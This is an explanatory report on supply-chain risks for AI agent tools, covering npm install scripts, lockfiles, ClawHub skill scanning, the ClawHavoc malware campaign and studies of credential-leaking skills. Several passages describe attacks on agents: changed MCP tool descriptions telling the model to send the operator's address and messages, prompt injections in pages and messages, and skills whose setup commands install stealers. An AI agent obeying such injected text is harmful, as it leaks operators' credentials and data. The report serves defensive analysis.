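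Dependabot avoids most of this drawback by proposing security updates immediately. Someone other than the publisher has to decide which updates are urgent enough for such an exemption, or attackers could label their malware a security fix. Installation software also needs a reliable age for what it downloads. PyPI closed one loophole in July 2026 by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that, an attacker could have added a harmful file to a version that looked old enough to be safe.

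### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A cooldown could stop reducing the number of victims if everyone used it and people discovered malware only by installing it. In the invented example, if all 10,000 operators waited three days, every removal would also come three days later, and the average number of victims would return to 2,500.

But much detection does not depend on victims. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious dependency within six minutes of its publication, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*. That was about 15 minutes before the first harmful version of axios came out. Koi's software found the change in postmark-mcp by comparing its behaviour across versions. For such attacks, a cooldown gives scanners and registries time to act. It helps less with code like event-stream's, which activated only in one particular app.

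With its default settings, npm lets users install a new version immediately, while pnpm users wait a day. Early installers unintentionally warn everyone else when an update is malicious. Hobbyists who never change npm's defaults are likely to be among those early installers.

### What tool registries require

ClawHub publishers sign in through GitHub, and OpenClaw's *Auth* describes no separate second factor for ClawHub, so an attacker who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can publish as its owner. ClawHub's command-line program also saves a ClawHub token in a settings file on the publisher's computer, where a worm like Shai-Hulud could look for it.

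Trusted publishing is optional on ClawHub and available only for plugins, whose authors can set it up after a first ordinary release. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, authors who automate skill releases should use a stored token. ClawHub has far more skills than plugins, so trusted publishing is unavailable for most of its catalogue.

ClawHub requires automated security checks on every release. A new version stays out of search results and downloads until it passes, and a release whose checks time out never becomes public. Ordinary publishers do not need a second person's approval, and the guide describes no waiting period after the checks. The new owner of a skill normally has to accept the transfer, which protects people from receiving projects they don't want but does not stop an attacker who wants the skill. Telling operators about a change of owner before the next update would let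 them reconsider using the skill.

The MCP Registry accepts short-lived credentials from GitHub Actions for its name check, but it also allows long-lived tokens. The registry stores no code, so any further protection for a server published on npm has to come from npm.

npm's extra rules for high-impact accounts suit agent tools poorly, since they depend on how widely people use a package. By Koi's count, postmark-mcp had 1,500 downloads a week, far below the million that triggered npm's two-factor mandate in 2022. Yet it could read every email that its users' agents sent. A registry could instead apply its strictest rules to tools that handle mail, passwords or payments, however few people install them.

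### Remote servers that change without an update

An operator can keep a local MCP server at a version they trust because its code is on their own machine. A remote server runs on its author's machine, and the operator's agent has only its address. When the agent connects, it requests the names and descriptions of the server's tools. The author can change these, or the code behind the tools, at any time. Such changes don't go through a registry, so cooldowns and staged publishing don't apply to them.

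A changed tool description alone can cause harm, because the model reads it as part of its instructions. Alice's weather tool might at first require only a city, but its description could later instruct the model to include the operator's home address and recent messages "for better accuracy". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls this a rug pull and notes that current agent software does not warn operators when a tool's definition changes.

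An agent framework could save a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the operator approves it, then ask for approval again if the description changes. Operators might see many such requests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive versions and found that their developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Most of these changes were presumably harmless, and people who repeatedly approve harmless changes may stop reading them.

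*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked an MCP registry for 89 days, found that checking only the servers that change often, though less work, misses too many changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and periodically rechecking the whole catalogue.

Fingerprints have a more basic limit, because they cover only what the server shows the agent. If postmark-mcp had been a remote server, its author could have added the hidden recipient on his own machine and left every description unchanged. The operator would have had no new code to inspect and no warning from the framework. The extra copies might still have appeared in the email service's logs, where Postmark told its customers to look.

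## Dependencies: how much unreviewed code and text an agent takes in

A malicious update can reach an operator through a package they have never heard of. Suppose Alice's weather server uses a library that reads dates. That library is a direct dependency of the server, and any packages the library uses are indirect dependencies. The installation software downloads them all automatically, so an operator who chose one package has to trust everyone who can publish any of the others.

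*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages and counted the people who could publish each one. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, so nearly all of the 79 were indirect. JavaScript does not give packages separate permissions, so any of them can read the same files and use the same network connections as the whole program.

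These measurements end in April 2018, and npm has about six times as many packages today, so the current average may be quite different. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on only about 20 maintainers each. The researchers guessed that their developers were deliberately limiting dependencies.

### The chance of at least one compromise

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of compromising any given component of an agent in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* components stay safe is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 5% for 50 components, 8% for the 79 packages in the npm study and 63% for 1,000.

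Components are often compromised together, because one maintainer often publishes many packages and a worm like Shai-Hulud can infect them all. Suppose 25 maintainers each publish 40 of the 1,000 components, and an attacker who takes over an account poisons all 40. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one component is compromised is 2.5%, compared with 63% if the components were independent. The average number of poisoned components is still one a year, because each takeover poisons 40 of them. The simple formula therefore overstates how often an agent has a compromised component and understates how many are compromised at once.

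Many agents also use the same popular packages, so a problem in one package tends to harm many operators at once. Zimmermann's group estimated that 20 maintainer accounts could together affect more than half of npm.

A compromised component does not always harm the operator. Anyone who installed nothing during the axios attack, for example, escaped it.

### One agent's dependency tree

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in an installation, usually with a hash, a fingerprint of the package's contents. An installer that follows the lockfile fetches those versions and rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. The tree below shows which parts of a typical home assistant a lockfile could cover.

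```
Home assistant
├── OpenClaw, from npm                        yes
│   └── its direct and indirect dependencies  yes
├── Calendar plugin                           yes
│   └── the plugin's own dependencies         yes
├── Travel skill: instructions and scripts    yes
│   └── a program the skill needs             only if the skill names
│                                             an exact version
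├── Alice's weather server, on her machine    no
└── Web pages, emails and chat messages       no
```

Operators get less protection than OpenClaw's top-level dependencies suggest. OpenClaw's npm releases used to include a lockfile, which OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap* called "a receipt for the dependency tree". npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer reads lockfiles that arrive inside packages. owlstronaut (2026), the npm developer who made the change, advised package authors in *feat!: drop npm-shrinkwrap.json support* to put the dependencies inside the package instead.

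OpenClaw now does this for most of its own plugins but not for the main program. According to OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*, npm chooses the main program's dependencies when the program is installed. Two operators who install the same version of OpenClaw a week apart can therefore get different indirect dependencies. The maintainers still keep a lockfile for their own reviews, but an operator may not get the versions the maintainers reviewed.

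Operators can request an exact version of a plugin or a ClawHub skill. If they install a ClawHub plugin without naming a version, later update commands can move it to newer releases, as OpenClaw's *Install plugins* explains. ClawHub also records the version and hash of each installed skill, according to the *Safe Skill Installation Guide*, a personal guide for operators.

A locked skill can still bring in software that isn't locked. For example, OpenClaw's documentation describes a skill for using Google's Gemini from the command line. The skill installs "gemini-cli" through Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, but doesn't specify a version. Locking the skill preserves that instruction, but the version installed still depends on Homebrew.

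### Text that arrives while the agent works

Web pages and messages belong in the dependency tree because a language model receives them together with its operator's instructions and can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys text in a page, message or file as if its operator had written it. A web page can therefore change what an agent does without adding any code to the operator's computer.

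ClawHub's *Clawdocs Improved* describes a skill with scripts that download OpenClaw's documentation and store it locally. In its security summary, ClawHub calls the skill coherent but warns users to review the displayed installation command before running it. A lockfile could pin the skill's scripts to a specific version, but not the pages they download later, so anyone who can edit those pages can influence the agent.

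The skill's author could avoid this by including a copy of the documentation, though the copy would gradually go out of date. A fixed copy can't replace an inbox, because the agent reads the inbox for new messages. The operator can instead limit what the agent can do after reading a hostile message, for example with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to files, networks and credentials.

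### Install scripts and npm 12

Many npm packages include install scripts, which run as soon as npm has downloaded the package. Some compile part of the package for the user's computer, and others download a large file such as a web browser. npm used to run these scripts automatically for every direct and indirect dependency, with the permissions of the user who ran the install command. An attacker who added a script to one package could steal credentials before anyone used the package.

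Since version 12, npm has skipped dependencies' install scripts unless the user approves them. GitHub called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). GitHub explained that attackers used them to spread malware quickly, without waiting for a program to load the infected package. In *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, Gooding (2026) writes that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit npm since late 2025 had run during installation. Gooding's examples include the axios attack and a June 2026 attack that affected 57 packages from the Mastra project.

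Attackers in a campaign called Miasma had used a small build file to make npm run their code without a declared script. npm 12 also blocks these automatic builds and, by default, refuses dependencies from Git repositories or ordinary web addresses. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could replace the git program with another one, even if the user had turned scripts off.

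Some legitimate packages stopped working. npm prints a warning when it skips a script, but the installation still succeeds, and the program fails later when it tries to load a part that npm never compiled. Packages that need approval include better-sqlite3, which handles databases, and Playwright, which controls web browsers. A hobbyist who misses the warning may not notice the problem until an unattended job fails.

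The user can list the waiting scripts with one command and approve the ones they trust with another. The list shows the command each script would run but not which files it would read or whether it would use the network. Few hobbyists could judge from the command alone whether a script is safe. An approved package remains a risk if an attacker later takes it over.

Other package managers made similar choices earlier. Robert dates pnpm's change to January 2025, 18 months before npm's. Bun, another JavaScript tool, runs scripts only from packages on a trusted list. Composer, which installs PHP packages, has never run dependencies' scripts, and Go has no such scripts. Python can still run a package's code while building it from source, although most users now download prebuilt packages.

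OpenClaw installs plugins' dependencies with scripts turned off, whichever version of npm the operator has, according to its *Plugin dependency resolution*. For the main program, the installation command on npm 12 approves OpenClaw's own scripts.

The new default applies only in npm 12. Most users get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Node.js 26.7.0 still came with npm 11.19, which warns about install scripts but runs them anyway. An operator who installs the latest OpenClaw with npm 11.19 therefore gets neither the old lockfile nor the new block on scripts.

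Blocking install scripts also does nothing about code that waits until someone uses the package, as the malicious code in postmark-mcp and event-stream did.

### A similar rule for skills

A skill can call for extra software in two ways. It can declare an installer in a structured field, as the Gemini example does, or its instructions can include a setup command, which the agent runs with its ordinary command-line tool.

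npm's rule would be easy to copy for declared installers. OpenClaw already lets operators write an install policy that runs before a skill's declared installer and can block it. As a safety default, OpenClaw could skip every such installer until the operator had approved the exact program and version.

Commands in the instructions are harder to control, because the framework can't easily tell a setup step from the rest of the agent's work. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called bybit-trading that exploited this. Its command displayed what looked like the address of a macOS installer, then decoded a hidden instruction and ran a script from the attacker's server. That script showed a fake macOS password window.

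A workable rule might require skills to declare all their setup steps and require the operator's approval for any other attempt to install software. The framework could recognise common cases, such as a call to npm or Homebrew, or a downloaded script passed straight to the command line. It would miss a skill whose own script installed software in a less familiar way.

If a skill also had to complete its setup when the operator installed it, the operator would be there to answer the request. An agent that tried to install something new while the operator was asleep would have to skip the step and leave a message. Some jobs would fail as a result, as some packages do under npm 12, but a request made after setup would also be a useful warning sign.

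### How skills leak keys and passwords

Chen's group also measured how often skills expose credentials. On 12 February 2026, they took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and drew a random sample of 17,022. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 skills that might mishandle a key or password.

The researchers ran each of these skills in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that they could trace any leak to its skill. Each skill did its advertised job three times, then three more times with hostile text in the material it read, such as an instruction on a web page to reveal the API key. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak.

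They confirmed the problem in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and attributed the other 437 to carelessness. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker.

The most common careless mistake was a leftover debugging line that printed a key or token. Such lines and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in carelessly written skills. In an ordinary program, the key might appear only on the user's screen. An agent framework passes printed output back to the model, so the key becomes part of the conversation, and an attacker can later try to extract it through prompt injection. If the model runs on a provider's machines, the key has also left the operator's computer.

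Of the 520 skills, 283 leaked credentials in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in those runs but exposed credentials when they read planted hostile text. Freezing those skills at one version would leave them just as vulnerable, because the attack arrives in a page or message. The paper's count of 466 skills that leak "during normal execution" can only be right if it includes many that needed the hostile text.

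Some carelessly written skills put their authors at risk rather than their operators. The researchers found 107 skills that contained the author's own credentials, which anyone who downloaded the skill could use. More than 50 independent copies still contained credentials that had been deleted from the original, so an author in this position has to cancel the credentials as well.

About 72% of the cases with embedded credentials showed signs of AI-assisted programming. AI tools may be just as common among authors who didn't embed credentials, so this doesn't show that the tools caused the mistake.

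The 3.1% figure is a share of skills, and the share of installations could be quite different if popular skills are better or worse than average. The sample came from SkillsMP, and OpenClaw may handle some skills differently from Claude Code. The true rate in the sample could be higher, because the researchers ran only the skills their first filters flagged.

OpenClaw loads a skill's keys when the agent starts a run and removes them when the run ends. This shortens the exposure but doesn't stop a carelessly written skill from printing its key during the run. An operator can limit the damage by giving each skill a key that works for only one service and has few permissions.

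### Inventories and pinning without security staff

A component inventory, also called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in an installation and their versions. npm can produce one with a single command (npm, *12.0.0*, 2026). When a package turns out to be malicious, the owner can check the list for it. A company can give that job to its security team, but a hobbyist would have to hear about the attack and remember to look. An npm inventory would also omit remote servers, programs installed through Homebrew and the text of a skill's instructions.

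Hobbyists benefit more when someone else does the checking. Before each release, OpenClaw's automated checks compare the packages in the maintainers' lockfile with public security warnings. The checks block the release if they find known malware, but only warn the maintainers about ordinary security flaws. However, npm may install different versions on the operator's machine from those checked, and some malware is discovered only after the release. OpenClaw also turns off npm's check for known flaws when it installs plugins.

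Pinning means keeping a component at an exact version, and a hash confirms that its contents haven't changed. This protects an operator from a malicious update but not from a version that was already malicious when they chose it. Pinning also keeps fixes from reaching a program until someone updates the lockfile (Zimmermann et al.). At times, up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw.

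A hobbyist who pins every dependency and forgets to update them will eventually run an agent with many known vulnerabilities. A cooldown on new versions suits that hobbyist better because it delays updates without stopping them.

Pinning works well for hobbyists when the framework's maintainers do it. Operators then only have to decide whether to update OpenClaw, and each update brings a set of dependencies that the maintainers have tested together. OpenClaw had this arrangement before npm 12, and could restore it by including the dependencies in its main package. That would make the package larger, because some dependencies contain compiled code that differs between types of computer. OpenClaw leaves such dependencies out of several of its plugins for that reason.

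Registries could reduce the risk further by reviewing the few people and packages that most others rely on. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers behind an npm package. Vetting the code of the 300 most important packages would have a similar effect on the number of unreviewed packages. But reviewers would have to check every update too, and one new release of each of the top 400 packages contained more than 100,000 changed lines in total.

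## Scanning and removing malicious skills

Pinning a skill to an exact version doesn't help if its author wrote it to steal passwords. Hobbyists mostly depend on the registry to find and remove such skills. ClawHub began scanning every new skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, in February 2026. By then, attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

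At the start of February, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Most were advertised as popular kinds of tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, a YouTube summariser or a link to Gmail. Another 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the skills got people to install malware. They had a professional-looking "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected ZIP file, which kept antivirus software from scanning its contents. The file contained a trojan that could record keystrokes.

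Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal. The command hid its real instructions behind a harmless-looking address, as bybit-trading's did, and downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other computers and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The attack worked whenever a person, or an agent with command-line access, followed the setup instructions, and it did not depend on a flaw in OpenClaw.

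The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two offered a working search of a betting site, but a line deep in the code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which holds its keys, to an outside address.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, discovered the campaign with the help of his OpenClaw agent, Alex. Koi tells the story in the agent's voice and credits it with first asking what was in the skills it installed. The count is based on findings that Yomtov checked individually. Underhill (2026) reported the campaign on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*.

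By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share of the catalogue had fallen from 11.9% to 7.7%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

### Why published rates differ

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%. The highest comes from Bitdefender, which examined skills from OpenClaw's first weeks, according to Unit 42. Three other studies found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 entries. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, rated 49 as likely malicious. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills.

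| Study | Sample and date | What counted | How researchers confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Malware, backdoors and theft of credentials | One researcher checked each finding | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Serious risks from a standard list for language-model software | Rated "likely malicious" | 49 (1.9%) |
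| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills from seven registries, about March 2026 | Malicious behaviour | Two reviewers, and a third if they disagreed | 400 (0.27%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 entries on two registries, January 2026 | Intentional abuse | A test run, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |

Some of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. Koi examined ClawHub during an attack. The two registries that Liu's group used mainly index public GitHub repositories, so their totals include many skills that nobody had submitted to a registry. Wang found that about 0.6% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, more than four times the rate in the other six registries combined.

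A study's timing also affects its results, because honest authors kept adding skills to ClawHub while its staff removed malicious ones. Later studies therefore examined a larger and cleaner catalogue.

The studies also defined malicious skills differently. Koi's list consists mainly of skills that attack the person who installs them. *ClawdPwned* also includes a skill that runs several Reddit accounts to manipulate votes, which harms other people. Even with this broader definition, it found only a seventh as many malicious skills as Koi in a sample of similar size. Its figures need some caution, because it reports that 92.4% of its 49 malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, which is not a whole number of skills.

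Liu's group used the strictest test. They first searched skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then had to agree that a skill was malicious, and they confirmed 157. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 85 of these.

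This method missed attacks that take longer to start. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. If every such skill were malicious, the rate in the full sample would be about 4% instead of 0.16%. Many may be harmless, so the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. Wang's group ran the published version of this tool on 100 known malicious skills, and it caught nine.

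Wang's count is also a minimum, because the reviewers looked only at the 620 skills that their own detector had flagged.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco estimate from March that ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 skills, or about 20% of ClawHub. That percentage implies a catalogue of about 4,000 skills, but Koi had already counted over 10,700. The estimate probably comes from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier size of the registry.

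### ClawHub's scanning pipeline

ClawHub's first automated defence was VirusTotal, which Google owns. The Hacker News reported in February that ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through.

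ClawHub later added a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA and a language model that considers all the evidence. OpenClaw's announcement of the work with NVIDIA describes four steps for each new version of a skill:

1. **Static analysis** searches the skill's code and text for known warning signs, such as dangerous commands, exposed keys and downloads from untrusted sources.
2. **VirusTotal** runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses.
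3. **SkillSpector**, NVIDIA's scanner, combines fixed rules with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. Its findings are advice and cannot block a skill by themselves.
4. **ClawScan**, an AI agent from OpenAI's Codex line, receives the three results together with the skill's origin and moderation history. It returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

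ClawScan also produces a Skill Card, a summary of who published the skill, what it can do, where it came from and what the scan found. ClawHub checks these details itself instead of copying the publisher's description. An operator can read the card on the skill's web page or by typing a command.

"Suspicious" is a broad category. OpenClaw's *ClawHub Security Signals* page, which accompanies its published scan results, defines it as "review before trusting". One skill with this label controls Roku streaming devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill is genuine, but it accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its description does not properly disclose this.

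A "malicious" verdict can cover harm to people other than the operator. ClawScan gave this verdict to a browser skill that openly advertised ways to get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The person installing it would know what it did, but the owners of the websites it visited would have reason to object.

### What a scanner's flag is worth

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scan results for 67,453 skills listed on 31 May 2026. ClawScan had labelled 41,743 of them clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. The table counts a skill as flagged if a scanner marked it suspicious or malicious.

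| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 judged malicious | Flags per malicious skill caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 | 35 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 26 | 171 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 | 2,347 |

VirusTotal raised 35 flags for each malicious skill it caught, mainly because malicious skills were rare. It flagged 73% of the malicious skills and 7.5% of the rest. About three in every 1,000 skills in this catalogue would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag two of those three, along with about 75 others.

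The same scanner's flags would have been far more reliable during ClawHavoc. If 119 of 1,000 skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, the same detection rates would lead it to flag 87 malicious skills and 66 others. The chance that a flagged skill was malicious would be 57%, compared with 3% in May. Blocking every flagged skill might therefore be justified during an attack but not a few months later.

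Skills that SkillSpector flagged were less likely to receive a malicious verdict than those it did not flag (about 0.04% compared with 0.55%). Koc and colleagues counted a missing result as no flag, so SkillSpector may never have assessed some of the malicious skills it appears to have missed. It also looks for risky permissions more than for malware, and it flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills.

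All these calculations have a serious flaw. ClawScan received the scanners' results before it gave its verdict, so the 206 are not an independent measure of which skills are malicious. A VirusTotal flag may have led ClawScan to call a skill malicious, and the calculations would then count that verdict as evidence that VirusTotal was right. The data also show as clean any malicious skill that ClawScan and all three scanners missed.

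Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and ask others not to treat the verdicts as ground truth. Of ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts, 50 concerned skills that none of the scanners had flagged, so it was not simply copying their results. But it could return a verdict on very little evidence. In one published record, it rated a documentation skill clean, with low confidence, although the skill's files were missing from its workspace.

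### Why the scanners rarely agree

Only 468 skills had flags from all three scanners, and 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one. Koc and colleagues had expected the scanners to flag mostly the same skills. They attribute the difference to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal detects malware and addresses with a bad reputation, while SkillSpector assesses how much harm a skill's permissions could do.

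A skill can pass one test and fail the other. One with ordinary instructions may also contain a program that steals passwords. Conversely, the skill ClawHub Publishing Workflow passed all 63 antivirus checks listed on its page, but ClawHub advises people to install it only if they are comfortable giving an agent a maintainer's level of access.

The overlap is low partly because of how it was calculated. For each pair of scanners, the researchers divided the number of skills that both had flagged by the number that either had flagged. The highest result was 10.4%, for static analysis and SkillSpector. But SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis, so the result could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them.

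VirusTotal and static analysis offer better evidence of real disagreement. They flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

Blocking only skills that two scanners flag might reduce false alarms, but based on ClawHub's figures, it would have caught at most 34 of the 206 malicious skills. This is the practical reason to have a person or a model weigh the evidence, although it is hard to check whether ClawScan does this well.

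### Tests against attacks known to work

An independent test of the scanners needs skills whose behaviour researchers have established by other means. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214, using real malware and known prompt injections as examples.

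The researchers tested each generated skill in a sandbox. A coding agent loaded the skill and received an ordinary request, while monitoring software recorded the files, programs and network connections it used. The researchers kept the skill only if they observed the intended attack. An attack on the agent's instructions may leave no such record, so a second language model assessed the agent's reply. In those cases, the researchers also counted attacks that the agent noticed and refused, which makes the evidence weaker.

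The researchers tested 12 detector configurations. These five show the trade-off between missing attacks and raising false alarms:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

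Sentry's scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills, but at the same false-alarm rate it would flag almost 16,000 harmless skills in a catalogue the size of ClawHub's. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because the harmless skills in the test were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills from ClawHub, catching 87.9%. Most used ClawHavoc's method of getting people to install a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from just two accounts. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware this way but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. A scanner's high detection rate can therefore fall when attackers change their method.

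Most detectors were worse at catching attacks written as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of the attacks that used code but 75% of those that relied on prompt injection. Legitimate skills also tell an agent how to behave, so the scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. Only 12 of the 703 real skills contained attempts to change the agent's goals, identity or rules, but attackers may turn to this method as scanners get better at finding malware.

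Wang's group found that a test can overstate how reliable a detector's flags are. About 95% of their detector's flags were correct when they tested it on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, but that fell to 65% in the seven registries, where malicious skills were rare.

Guo's group did not test SkillSpector or ClawScan, so their results cannot show how often ClawHub's final verdict is right. ClawHub could find out by having people label a random sample of skills without seeing the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues propose human labels, but would concentrate on disputed cases. ClawHub would also need a random sample to estimate what all the scanners miss.

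### How much a registry should remove

The official MCP Registry does much less checking than ClawHub. Under its moderation policy, staff remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that do not work. They leave up buggy servers and those with security flaws, and advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They leave further checks to the package registries and marketplaces.

This policy suits a community project with little staff time and no code of its own to scan. It also lets marketplaces set different rules for different audiences. One for beginners might refuse any server that can delete files, while one for programmers might accept it. And if the central registry removed a server by mistake, that server could disappear from every marketplace at once.

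ClawHub has more reason to be strict, because it stores the skills and operators install them directly from it. For many hobbyists, nobody else will check a skill before it runs. ClawHub's rules, set out in OpenClaw's usage policy, go beyond malware and also prohibit disguised installation commands, undeclared demands for secret keys and bulk publishing of low-effort skills. ClawHavoc's Mac command would have broken the rule against disguised commands, whether or not a scanner recognised the program it downloaded.

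The MCP Registry's approach is weak for remote servers, because their code never passes through npm or PyPI and can change at any time. The registry can reasonably leave checks to others only if the operator's software gets its listings from a marketplace that runs those checks. An operator who connects directly to a server listed in the central registry gets almost no screening.

### What remains after a removal

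According to ClawHub's safety guide, staff can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a skill's listing. Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, which describes the staff's tool, includes commands to delete a whole skill or revoke one version. These measures protect people who have not yet installed the skill, but they do not remove existing installations, which are folders on operators' own computers.

Deleting that folder may not end the attack either. ClawHavoc's victims had installed a separate program, so they also had to clean the computer and replace any stolen passwords and keys. Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init that changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

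Copies of a removed skill can survive online. Guo's group searched mirrors of the registry and the edit histories of GitHub repositories, and recovered skills that ClawHub had removed. Other people can find the same files. Liu's group reported all 157 skills it had confirmed as malicious, and the two registries removed them or dropped them from their indexes. Dropping a skill from an index does not delete the GitHub repository that contains it.

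The MCP Registry marks a removed server as "deleted" but normally keeps its description available to other software. A marketplace or agent framework can use that status to hide the server or warn people who have installed it. The registry itself cannot disable an installed server, because it supplies only the server's description.

Koi offers a checker called Clawdex, which compares an operator's installed ClawHub skills with Koi's list of malicious ones. It can warn about a skill that seemed safe when it was installed. But Clawdex is an optional skill, so it helps only operators who seek it out and can tell it from the fake security scanners that Koi found.

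OpenClaw could issue such warnings by default. During its daily version check, it could download a list of revoked skills and compare it with the operator's record of installed skills. Doing the comparison on the operator's computer would avoid sending ClawHub a list of what each person had installed.

A stronger default would stop a revoked skill from running until the operator restores it. This would protect operators who ignore warnings or leave their agents unattended for weeks, but one mistaken verdict could break thousands of working agents at once. ClawHub could limit that risk by disabling only skills that a person has confirmed as malicious and sending a warning about the rest.

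### Who pays, and how authors can appeal

OpenClaw runs the full set of scans on thousands of new versions a day, using millions of tokens (the units in which model providers measure text) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawHub therefore pays the running cost of protecting its operators and depends on outside companies for much of the technology. A cut in donations or a change in a supplier's terms could weaken the checks. The MCP Registry avoids this expense, but the package registries and marketplaces have to pay it.

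Running each skill in a sandbox would give better evidence, but Koc and colleagues consider the expense an obstacle to doing this across a whole registry. In Liu's study, the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that their first search had picked out, which kept the entire analysis to about 72 hours on one large server. ClawHub could similarly reduce the expense by sandboxing only the skills on which its scanners disagree.

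Operators may eventually be able to do some scanning themselves. Ou's group built a detector that extracts the security-related parts of a skill and passes them to a small model, which can run on local hardware. It took less than half a minute per skill. On *MalSkillBench*, it scored 0.905 on a scale that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of its flags that were correct, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.807 on a set that included the attacks Liu's group confirmed in public registries.

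Mistaken flags also harm authors. ClawScan marked more than a third of the catalogue suspicious, and a hobbyist who publishes one skill may not know how to respond. OpenClaw lets owners see diagnostic information about their hidden listings. They can also request a new scan with a typed command and, in some cases, submit an appeal explaining what they have changed or why the flag is wrong. There is a separate form for banned accounts.

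A new scan is a quick remedy if the author has fixed a real problem. If the scanners wrongly flagged the skill, a new scan may repeat the mistake, so the author needs a person to look at it. After a severe finding, OpenClaw can also place the publisher under a moderation hold, and that person's future releases may start out hidden until staff have reviewed the problem.

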